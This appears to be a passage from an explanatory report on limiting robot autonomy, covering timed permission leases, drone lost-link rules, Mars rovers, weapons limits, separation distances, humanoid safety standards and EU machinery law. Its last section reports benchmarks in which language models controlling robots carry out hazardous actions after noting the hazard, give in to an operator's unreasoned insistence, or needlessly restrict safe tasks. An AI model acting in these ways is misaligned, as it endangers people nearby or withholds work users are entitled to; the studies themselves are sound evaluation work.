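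The proof covers any pattern of lost messages. If the surgeon's request is lost, neither device leaves its safe state, and the laser scalpel times out after 5 seconds and can send the request again. If the ventilator's acceptance is lost, the ventilator pauses but the laser never gets approval, so the patient goes without oxygen for no purpose, though only until the lease ends. The same happens if the surgeon stops cutting early and the message to the ventilator is lost. In the worst case, the supervisor detects falling blood oxygen but none of its commands get through. The laser then stays on and the ventilator stays paused until their timers run out, so the lease limits how long the patient is in danger but doesn't remove the danger.

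Nobody can renew these leases. The surgeon has to make a new request after both devices have returned to their safe states and the supervisor has waited its 13 seconds, which gives the patient time to breathe. If the surgeon could renew, a series of short leases might add up to a fatal pause. A design that allows renewal needs a separate cap on total lease time wherever harm builds up.

To test the pattern, Tan and colleagues used three computers in place of the supervisor, ventilator and laser. A volunteer wore a blood-oxygen sensor and breathed in time with a display, while a Wi-Fi transmitter two metres from the supervisor disrupted the radio link. In an hour of trials with leases, the simulated surgeon fired the laser 38 times without breaking a safety rule. In an hour without leases, the surgeon fired it 23 times and there were 7 violations. In a second experiment, a camera had to record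 every risky movement of a balancing machine. There were no violations in 27 movements with leases, and 13 in 24 movements without them.

These trials were short and involved no patient or working laser. The proof is better evidence that the pattern is safe, as long as the timers work and each device can always reach its safe state. The trials show how often a design that relies on stop messages fails on a bad link.

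They also contain needless interventions. In one of the half-hour trials, the simulated surgeon's cuts had exponentially distributed lengths averaging 18 seconds. About a third of such cuts would last longer than 20 seconds, so the lease would interrupt them even if every message arrived. In that trial, the lease ended 5 of 19 cuts. Tan and colleagues count these five as rescues, but some were probably just long cuts, and a real surgeon would have found the interruption a nuisance.

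The main alternative is for the supervisor to contact every device constantly. In the polling design that Tan and colleagues used for comparison, it does so every 50 milliseconds, and each message includes instructions for several periods ahead in case the link breaks. This works much like a very short lease with constant renewal. Both designs kept to the safety rules in simulation, but they performed differently:

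| Measure | Leases | Polling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of radio time used | At most 0.65% | At least 5.69% |
| Longest wait for approval when half of messages fail | 10 s | 2.52 s |
| Longest extra pause when half of messages fail | 31.03 s | 0.671 s |
| Highest share of radio time with 12 pairs of machines | 5.86% | 91.72% |

When no more than 5% of messages failed, leases also gave slightly faster responses. Polling is the better choice for one patient on a very bad link, where 30 extra seconds without oxygen matter far more than radio time. With a dozen machines on one channel, polling leaves almost no spare capacity. A designer could combine the two methods by using leases in general and repeating only the cancel message until the other device confirms it.

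### How long should a lease last?

A short lease stops a machine during brief outages that would have done no harm, and a long one lets it travel further without supervision. If outages last 5 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, the share that outlast a lease of L seconds is

e^(−L/5)

The table applies this to a robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and loses its connection 20 times a day. All the numbers are illustrative.

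| Lease | Outages that outlast it | Stops per day | Distance travelled before it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 36.8% | 7.4 | 7.5 m |
| 10 s | 13.5% | 2.7 | 15 m |
| 20 s | 1.8% | 0.4 | 30 m |
| 30 s | 0.25% | 0.05 | 45 m |

Extending the lease from 10 to 20 seconds avoids more than two stops a day but adds 15 metres of unsupervised travel. Extending it to 30 seconds adds another 15 metres but avoids only about one more stop every three days.

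The table assumes the robot has a full lease when the outage begins, which is nearly true if it renews every second. If it renews a 10-second lease only every 5 seconds, it may have just 5 seconds left when the link drops, so it would stop in up to 37% of outages. Frequent renewal therefore reduces needless stops without increasing the maximum distance.

Real outages may also fit the curve badly. A robot that enters a basement or passes behind a steel building can lose contact for minutes. Suppose 5% of outages last five minutes and the rest follow the curve. The 30-second lease would then expire in about 5.2% of outages instead of 0.25%, and no lease of reasonable length would help much. Mapping the dead zones and sending the robot around them would work better, as would letting it cross a known dead zone under a separate permission.

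A gradual fallback can save some of the lost work. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s after 5 seconds without contact, it covers 20 metres in 30 seconds rather than 45. The designer can also give each action its own lease. A delivery robot might keep driving along a pavement for 30 seconds on old permission but enter a road only if it has renewed within the past two seconds. For both rules, what lies within the distance the robot can cover matters more than the number of seconds. Travelling 45 metres along an empty warehouse aisle is much less of a concern than travelling 15 metres past a school gate.

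### How long can a person look away?

An automatic renewal shows that the link works, but not that anyone is paying attention. If the lease is meant to guarantee human supervision, a person has to renew it, and the number of machines one person can supervise then limits the whole service.

The roboticists Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen measured this with neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. A vacuum cleaner in an empty room has a long neglect time, and the same machine in a room full of cables has a shorter one. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working well again. Their estimate of how many robots one person can handle is

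robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works well for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can handle an estimated five robots. While the operator helps one robot, the other four work through their neglect time, and each needs help just as the operator becomes free.

That schedule works only if the robots need help in turn, their problems are unrelated, and the operator loses no time switching between them. If the robots need help at random times, with the same averages, two will often need it at once. Standard queueing theory, with exponentially distributed times, predicts that on average only about 3.2 of the five robots will be working, instead of 4, and nearly one will be waiting in the queue. The estimate is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a safe staffing level, and it fails completely when one cause affects many machines at the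 same time, as in the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan.

Leases also affect the calculation. If the operator has to renew each robot's lease every 2 minutes and each renewal takes a minute of checking, the effective neglect time is 2 minutes, and the estimate drops from 5 robots to 3. A renewal that takes only a second would avoid that loss, but an operator who presses a button every second or so soon stops checking anything. It is better to make the lease about as long as the robot's real neglect time in its current surroundings, and to shorten it where the surroundings get harder. The operator also needs time to understand a situation before acting, as car drivers do when an automated system hands back control.

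### Drones that lose their link

A pavement robot can usually stop and wait when its lease ends. A drone uses energy just to stay where it is, so it can wait only temporarily. It has four main options, and many consumer drones let the pilot choose among some of them before take-off.

| Response | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The outage is short | The battery drains, and in a dead zone the link never comes back |
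| Return | Home is within range and the way is clear | The route may cross a building, a restricted area or other traffic |
| Land | The ground below is open | The drone may come down on a road, on water or on a person |
| Continue | The route already has approval and the drone can avoid aircraft by itself | Nobody can redirect it if conditions change |

A sensible procedure often uses several of these in order, such as hovering briefly, then returning, then landing if the battery runs low. Fixed times for each step work poorly. Suppose a drone is 6 kilometres from home with 20 minutes of battery and must keep 3 minutes in reserve. At 10 m/s it needs 10 minutes to return, so it can hover for 7 minutes first. A headwind of 4 m/s raises the return time to nearly 17 minutes and leaves about 20 seconds for hovering. A rule to hover for two minutes, which is safe in calm air, would then make the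 drone use part of its reserve.

A geofence limits where the drone may go. The drone compares its own position with a stored boundary, so the limit still applies after the link fails. The drone has to brake before it reaches the edge. At 15 m/s with a deceleration of 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 metres to stop, and an allowance of 5 metres for positioning error brings the buffer to 42.5 metres. A larger weakness is that radio interference can block satellite positioning as well as the control link. The drone can then no longer locate the boundary or navigate home, and may have to land where it is.

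US guidance has long expected operators to plan for losing contact with an aircraft. A National Academies report quotes a definition of lost-link procedures as preprogrammed or predetermined steps that keep the aircraft safe. Under that definition, the procedures must include flight termination, or deliberately ending the flight, if the link cannot be re-established.

For most commercial drones in the United States, the stricter limit is still the pilot's eyesight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the Part 107 rules, in force since 2016, require an individual waiver before such a drone can fly beyond visual line of sight. This keeps a person close to each flight, but it also restricts drones during disasters, when the area to be inspected may stretch for dozens of miles.

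In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published Part 108, a proposed replacement for routine flights. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operator would need approval for a defined flying area, and would have to state its boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights. The operator would also have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for losing contact. The fact sheet does not prescribe one of the four responses for all operators, which is reasonable, since the best response over farmland may be dangerous over a town. It also lists five categories of population density, with tighter restrictions as density rises.

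A drone out of contact would still have to avoid other aircraft. Under the proposal, it would automatically detect and avoid those that broadcast their position. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that an aircraft that doesn't broadcast would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone, with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Its pilot would then have to spot a small drone in time, and with contact lost, no operator could move the drone out of the way. AVweb also mentions a Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

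In early December 2026 the final rule had not appeared. The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December, and an executive order had set an earlier target of 1 February. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a long government shutdown and the decision to take more comments on location tracking and detection technology. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said at an industry event that the department did not want to commit to one technology and that the final rule would closely resemble what the public had already seen.

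A less prominent proposal would require operators to report losses of control or communication, unplanned landings and malfunctions that take a drone outside its authorised area, along with each drone's total flight hours. These reports could be especially useful because regulators could then calculate how often links fail per flight hour and how often the fallback works, and use this evidence to compare procedures.

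### Rovers that work between contacts

Mars rovers are normally out of contact. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach one, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The Perseverance rover could reach a top speed of 120 metres an hour, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*. At that speed, it could travel 80 metres between taking a picture of a hazard and receiving a stop command, even if an engineer on Earth sent the command as soon as the picture arrived. Mission staff therefore send a plan in advance, and the rover carries it out alone.

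Perseverance's driving software, AutoNav, has limited authority. Human planners choose the general route, and AutoNav finds a way around the rocks. It can process images while the wheels turn. This helps explain why Perseverance drives faster than the older Curiosity rover, which covers about 20 metres an hour with an earlier version of the software. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% (about 15.6 kilometres) of the 17.7 kilometres that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record was 2.4 kilometres, which the Opportunity rover took 14 years to reach.

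NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* says Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that other NASA rovers would have needed. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* reports that the rover drove 759 metres there and avoided hazards that satellite images did not show. The drive took six Martian days, not counting days for science, and the engineer Tyler Del Sesto estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more. These comparisons are informed estimates, because no other rover crossed the field. If planners had to wait for new pictures before each short drive, that waiting would have caused most of the delay.

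Rovers also choose some of their own scientific targets. A system called AEGIS picks rocks for a laser instrument that analyses their chemistry, using criteria that scientists set beforehand. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Raymond Francis and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, the system aboard Curiosity selected the most desired kind of material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. A wrong choice wastes one measurement, so mission staff can reasonably let the software choose without review. Driving mistakes can do much more harm, because a rover can get stuck and never drive again, as Spirit did in soft sand in 2009.

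Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to do part of the human planners' job for the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. Claude set the waypoints, which are the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the model worked from the same images and data as human planners, including orbital pictures and elevation maps. It used these to identify sand traps, boulder fields and rocky outcrops. The second drive covered 246 metres, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence just drove NASA's robotic rover on Mars*.

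Some coverage made the rover sound more autonomous than it was. Despite its headline, ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control for Two Days* explains that AutoNav took over once the waypoints were in place. The language model ran on Earth before the drive and did not control the wheels. NASA says the route needed no input from human route planners, but a machine-written summary on Particle.news says engineers reviewed the plan, made minor edits and tested it on a virtual copy of the rover before sending it. If that summary is right, people still decided whether to use the model's route.

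The two drives show that a language model can plan a rover's route without giving the rover more authority between contacts, but they are too few to estimate how often such a planner would choose a dangerous route. People also have hours to check the plan, which is rarely possible with a robot on a pavement.

The rovers can operate alone for long periods because of their surroundings as much as their software. Perseverance moves at about 3 centimetres a second where there are no vehicles or pedestrians, and if it is unsure how to proceed, it can stop and wait for instructions from Earth. A needless stop may lose a day of science but seldom puts anything in danger. A delivery robot with the same software would have a much shorter neglect time.

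### Time and area limits on weapons

With weapons, a mistaken action can kill someone, and stopping too early can leave people undefended. In its May 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, geographical area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. It also called for effective human supervision, with the ability to step in and switch the weapon off.

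US policy includes a looser version of the same idea. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires testing to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area.

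Time and area need separate limits because the area a moving weapon can search grows with the square of the time. At 100 km/h, a loitering munition, which circles while it looks for a target, can get about 8 kilometres from its starting point in 5 minutes, which puts roughly 220 square kilometres within its reach. In 30 minutes it can get 50 kilometres away, and that area is 36 times larger. The commander's information also goes out of date, since a road that was empty at launch may have a convoy of refugees on it half an hour later.

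Opponents of new treaty limits, including the United States and Russia, argue that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. They can also point out that fixed time limits fit the legal question poorly, since an hour over open sea may endanger fewer civilians than a minute over a city. That is a good argument against one universal limit, but a much weaker one against requiring commanders to set a limit for each attack based on what they know about the area. The ICRC's proposal leaves room for limits set this way.

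The military objection to leases is that if a ship's automatic gun switches off when its permission expires, an attacker may only have to wait, or jam the link if a distant operator has to renew the permission. Leases are therefore a poor fit for a defensive gun whose crew is beside it and can switch it on and off directly, and a better fit for a munition that flies out of contact. A timer set before launch works without a link, so jamming cannot extend the munition's authority. The designers still have to choose what the munition does when the timer expires, since it carries explosives and may be unable to land. It could, for example, disarm itself or crash in a place the commander has chosen.

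Campaigners for stricter rules object that time and area limits don't ensure that a weapon identifies its target correctly. It can mistake a tractor for a tank in the first minute, well inside its permitted area. They also criticise the US directive for its flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for allowing a senior official to waive its special review in cases of urgent military need.

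Verifying a limit on duration may be the hardest problem, because the limit might be one line of software that an army could change in minutes. Inspectors can count missiles, but they couldn't tell from the outside whether a weapon had the limit. Logs of when each permission began and ended could help investigators after an attack, provided the army that used the weapon kept them intact and agreed to hand them over.

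## How close may a robot work to people, and what does the distance cost?

A person may keep walking towards a robot arm while it brakes, so an arm that shares its workspace with people has to allow for their movement as well as its own. Designers limit such an arm in two main ways. Speed and separation monitoring makes it slow down or stop before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting lets it touch people but caps the force of contact.

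Both methods appear in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Robot Report explains that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements for collaborative robots. IBF Solutions also lists hand-guided control, in which a worker leads the arm. The second part of ISO 10218 excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover a delivery robot on a pavement, although the same physics applies there.

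### The separation formula

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, give the ISO/TS 15066 formula for the protective distance S as

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + b + C + zᵣ + zₛ

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vₕ | Speed at which the person approaches | 1.6 m/s |
| vᵣ | Speed at which the robot approaches the person | 1 m/s |
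| tᵣ | Time the system needs to detect the person and start braking | 0.1 s |
| tₛ | Time the robot then needs to stop | 0.3 s |
| b | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part, such as an outstretched arm, can enter the zone before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m, together with zᵣ and zₛ |
| zᵣ, zₛ | Possible errors in the robot's position and the sensor's measurement | Included above |

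The braking distance assumes constant deceleration, so the robot averages 0.5 m/s for 0.3 seconds. The formula then gives

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres

The person's walking accounts for 64 centimetres of that. The robot can reduce this distance by stopping sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. In the table, only the reaction time and the robot's speed change, and the brakes stay the same.

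| Reaction time | Robot speed | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1 m/s | 1.61 m |
| 0.1 s | 1 m/s | 1.09 m |
| 0.05 s | 1 m/s | 0.96 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m |
| 0.05 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.58 m |

Halving the robot's speed saves 40 centimetres, about three times as much as halving the reaction time, because a slower robot also stops sooner. Faster sensing, however, doesn't slow production. The 1.6 m/s is the worst-case walking speed in another standard, ISO 13855. Someone running at 3 m/s would need 1.65 metres instead of 1.09.

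### Limits on contact

Designers who allow contact have to cap both force and pressure, because the same push does more harm through a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram sack, produces 5 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 20 square centimetres, but 200 through a corner of half a square centimetre. They also have to distinguish a passing blow from trapping a hand against a table, since a trapped hand cannot recoil.

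Another way to check a moving arm is to calculate its kinetic energy, ½mv². Kim and colleagues did this for a two-armed robot that solders cables to electric motors, using energy limits from a safety framework called SARA. The arm with more energy carried at most 0.295 joules at the reduced speed the robot uses near people. The last column of the table is a separate example of an arm that strikes with an effective mass of 4 kilograms.

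| Body region | Energy limit | Share of the limit that the soldering robot's arm reached | Top speed for a 4 kg mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 0.49 m/s |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | 0.81 m/s |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% | 0.89 m/s |

Kim and colleagues considered a blow to the head unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. But a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped cable would put their head in that range. Slowing the arms to about 43% of normal speed near people, instead of 70%, would meet even the limit for the face. The analysis covers only blunt blows from which the body can move away, but one of the arms holds a soldering iron, which can burn someone at any speed.

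Force limits need no empty floor around the robot, but they slow it down whenever they apply. If the 4-kilogram arm might hit a hand, it has to stay below 0.49 m/s, so a movement it could make at 1 m/s takes about twice as long. Designers can combine the two methods by letting the arm run at full speed while nobody is near and slowing it to a speed safe for contact as someone approaches.

### What flexible zones save

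The soldering robot combines them this way. It worked without a fence on a production line in Pohang, South Korea, where it processed 108 motors in just over five hours. A laser scanner fed a neural network that predicted which parts of the surrounding space were occupied. The robot stopped if anything entered its active workspace and slowed to 70% of normal speed if someone was in a strip extending 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table.

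To measure the time lost, Kim and colleagues recorded the movements of the robot and the workers during production of 10 motors, then replayed them under different rules. They compared each rule with a robot that never slowed down for people. The last column applies their percentages to the robot's normal 159-second cycle.

| Rule | Added production time | Added time per motor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anything comes within 20 cm of the table | 23% | 37 s |
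| Stop zones around each part of the arm, which grow and shrink with its speed | 11% | 17 s |
| Neural monitor with a slow zone and a stop zone | 9% | 14 s |

The zones based on the ISO formula achieved most of the saving. The neural monitor added a small gain, which may come partly from letting the robot keep moving slowly close to people. The monitor has no safety certification. The replay was short and cannot show how workers would have moved if the robot had behaved differently. The researchers work for Neuromeka, the robot's maker.

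None of the rules involved a fence, though a fence might not have delayed the robot any more than they did. A worker visits the soldering cell every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload it. If each visit through a gate stopped the robot for a minute, the robot would lose 7 or 8% of its time, and people walking past would never interrupt it. But a fence takes up floor space, and the worker could not reach in while the robot kept working.

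*A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025) also found that a robot that completed six cycles a minute when alone lost less output if it slowed when someone was in an outer zone than if it stopped as soon as it detected them. Smoothing the changes in speed reduced output somewhat but prevented jerks, which are dangerous when a robot is carrying something heavy.

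Laboratory tests have produced larger time savings. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a controller by Scalera and colleagues that recalculates its safety zones as the robot moves. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones under ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method. These tests assumed that the robot already had the person's position, which is much harder to establish on a factory floor where equipment blocks the view.

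Bajrami and colleagues tried a simpler change in two working factory cells. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software replayed their paths against each permitted size of stop zone. In one cell, the recommended distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Output rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, which the researchers call indicative because the sample is small.

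A smaller zone may not make a robot more productive, because the robot must move slowly enough to stop within it. With the brakes in the worked example, reducing the distance from 1.09 to 0.9 metres would lower the permitted speed from 1 to 0.78 m/s. Whether that change raises productivity depends on how many people walk through the larger zone on their way somewhere else.

Suppose a robot loses 9 seconds of production each time it stops because someone has entered its safety zone. A large zone lets it run at full speed, while a small one limits it to 90% of that speed but is entered by a fifth as many people. If 20 people an hour enter the large zone, the robot loses the equivalent of 180 seconds of production an hour. With the small zone it loses 396, mostly through slower movement. At 60 people an hour, it loses 540 seconds with the large zone and 468 with the small one.

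The camera can only recommend a zone, and a safety engineer decides whether to adopt it, so a mistake in the camera's analysis can waste production but cannot by itself make the cell less safe. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company willing to test the system. The two that took part were reluctant to alter a design that had already passed safety acceptance, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Choosing the zone before the cell goes into service would avoid that problem, but the engineer would then need traffic data from somewhere else.

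### The freezing robot problem

A cautious robot crossing a busy station, with people coming from every direction, may find no safe path and stop. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause addressed it in *Unfreezing the robot*.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names growing uncertainty about where pedestrians will be as one cause of robots freezing in crowds. Suppose a robot knows a pedestrian's position to within 30 centimetres and allows for another 50 centimetres of error for each second it looks ahead. Two seconds ahead, the area it must avoid is 2.6 metres wide. Four seconds ahead, it is 4.6 metres wide, so one pedestrian can block a 4-metre corridor.

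Better prediction alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. It is 60 centimetres wide and needs 20 centimetres of clearance on each side, and two people are approaching 80 centimetres apart. A planner that treats their paths as fixed will never use that gap. In practice, each person would probably step 10 centimetres aside, as they would for another pedestrian, and the robot would fit.

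A cooperative planner predicts the robot's and the pedestrians' movements together, so it can allow for people adjusting slightly to make room. The robot may then move steadily towards a gap, which also shows people where it is going. People find it harder to make room for a robot that keeps swerving or stopping.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that predicts where it is likely to freeze or get in people's way, and steers around that area. The developers report that it froze over 80% less often than earlier methods in challenging situations, and that its success rate rose by up to 50%. These results come from their own simulations and indoor trials, but they suggest that a robot can avoid much of its freezing without depending on people to make room.

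Relying on people to yield is risky because some won't. They may be blind, looking at a phone, pushing a wheelchair or too young to understand what the robot is doing. If 98% of people step aside and a robot passes 500 a day, it meets ten who don't. The planner can therefore assume that people will yield, but a separate monitor, such as a control barrier function, should assume that each person may keep coming.

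The robot can keep moving under that stricter check if it slows down. With the same brakes and reaction time as the arm in the worked example, it needs 1.09 metres of separation at 1 m/s but only 0.51 metres at 0.25 m/s. A light, padded robot that meets the contact limits could pass closer. In a crowd, creeping forward is often a better fallback than stopping, because a robot stopped in a doorway blocks people's way.

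### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power is a reasonable fallback for a four-wheeled cart, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. A 60-kilogram humanoid that is 1.7 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 500 joules when it falls to the floor. That is around 300 times the energy limit for a blow to the chest, although a person underneath might not absorb all of that energy.

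The robot can also fall on anyone standing closer than its own height. An emergency stop that cut its power when a person was 1.09 metres away could make it fall on that person. It would be safer to keep the balance system running while the robot stands still, then have it kneel or sit. This works only if the battery, sensors and balance software keep working during the emergency, so designers also need a plan for when they fail.

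The British standards body BSI says existing standards leave a gap for actively balancing robots that move around industrial sites. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that must balance actively. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 should fill part of that gap. By June 2026 it was a committee draft at the consultation stage (30.20). ISO says it covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and does not cover robots whose travel a person controls entirely. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

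Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, told an industry conference that the project's target publication date was around May 2028. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the project.

China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to exceed 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). At that rate, Chinese factories would build well over 100,000 more before the ISO standard appears. The mandatory Chinese standard described in the article covers matters such as privacy and emotional dependence rather than falls. In March 2026, China also presented a broader national system of humanoid standards, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts, according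 to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* (2026).

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It includes rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can perform all its essential safety functions while travelling and working without an operator's constant involvement. A driverless warehouse cart is a typical example.

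Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. The rule sets no minimum distance, so manufacturers still need something like the ISO formula to decide how early the machine should react.

The regulation also defines a supervisor, who oversees the machine from a distance but does not have to watch it all the time. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it has to meet these requirements:

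- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, with alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention.
- The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands work only if the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
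- The machine cannot operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

The machine's own control system must still perform the safety functions when it receives a remote command. A supervisor who presses "start" should therefore not be able to drive a cart into someone the cart's sensors have detected.

The requirement for an active supervisory function resembles a lease, but the provision doesn't specify how long a connection can be down before the function counts as inactive. It also doesn't limit the number of machines per supervisor, so an active function doesn't guarantee that anyone has time to respond to its alerts.

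Anyone who steers a machine remotely counts as a driver rather than a supervisor. By law, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it receives no validation signal, or heartbeat, within a specified time.

The regulation comes close to requiring bounded autonomy for machines whose behaviour changes through learning. These machines may not act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A camera that resized its own stop zone would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, whereas Bajrami and colleagues' camera leaves the change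 to an engineer.

Humanoids may have particular trouble with the rule that an interruption to the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. An emergency stop must not create additional risks either. The regulation allows an operational stop that leaves the motors powered, if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. That would let a humanoid stand still under power, but its maker would still have to ensure that a dead battery doesn't create a hazard.

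Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the requirements for high-risk AI systems in machines will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying directly under the EU's AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add these more detailed rules. They will matter to manufacturers that want to sell vision systems that detect people, or learned safety monitors like the one on the soldering robot, in the EU.

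## How can a robot that plans with a language model be held to its permissions?

A robot that only solders cables needs rules about how it moves, but a home robot that plans with a language model also needs rules about what it does, because its owner can ask for anything. Suppose someone asks it to take a bottle of tablets to the next room. The route, speed and grip are the same whether the person waiting there is the patient or a three-year-old, so a monitor that checks only distance and force would approve both trips.

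The robot needs limits on both motion and meaning, since it could knock the patient over while running a permitted errand. Limits on motion cover speed, force and distance from people, and depend on measurements. Limits on meaning cover which object the robot may carry, to whom and for what purpose, and depend on facts such as what the bottle contains and who is in the room.

### How well current models judge hazards

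The simplest design leaves questions of meaning to the planning model. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless in itself but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one task, the robot had to move a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. The models took the dangerous action in 14% of trials when asked in a chat what an imagined robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm.

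The increase came entirely from the three models with openly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. Among the closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never exceeded 10%. But when they controlled the robot step by step, the two GPT models left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9 to 12% for the other four models. Caution doesn't account for all of the unfinished tasks, because some stalled after the simulated arm failed to carry out a movement.

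In 73% of the dangerous trials, the model flagged the hazard before it went ahead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway and planned to mention the gas in its final report.

Alt also had a scripted operator insist whenever a model refused, without giving any new information about the hazard. The models gave in 10% of the time in chat and 22% of the time when controlling the robot, usually after the first reassurance, though the GPT models never did. Alt suggests that anyone overriding a refusal should have to acknowledge the specific hazard, and that rules should specify who may override one. Otherwise, anyone can loosen the robot's limits by telling it "it's fine".

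*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of responses. A model had to decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, add safeguards, recover from a failure or call a person. It also had to identify any risk and propose a workable next step. The best of sixteen models, Claude Opus 5.5, got everything right in 56.1% of 1,092 single-image tasks and 61.5% of 540 tasks with image sequences.

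Claude Opus 5.5 was much more often too cautious than too permissive. On single images, it restricted 49.2% of the tasks that were safe to carry out as requested, but told the robot to proceed in only 4.6% of the cases that called for intervention. Several smaller open models had the opposite problem. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, restricted only 1.9% of the safe single-image tasks but proceeded in 64.7% of the cases that called for intervention. Extra safety training cut its rate of wrongly proceeding to 7% but raised its rate of needless restriction to 17.4%. On image sequences, the training raised the model's score from 13.1% to 27.4%, and it stopped proceeding where it should have intervened. But it needlessly restricted 71.9% of safe tasks, up from 47.4%.

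The scenes in *EmbodiSafety* come from AI-generated video, and the models answered questions about them without controlling a robot. Since Alt found that some models act much less safely than their answers suggest, these scores may be too favourable. Something outside the planner therefore needs to enforce a robot's permissions.

### Written rules that filter tasks

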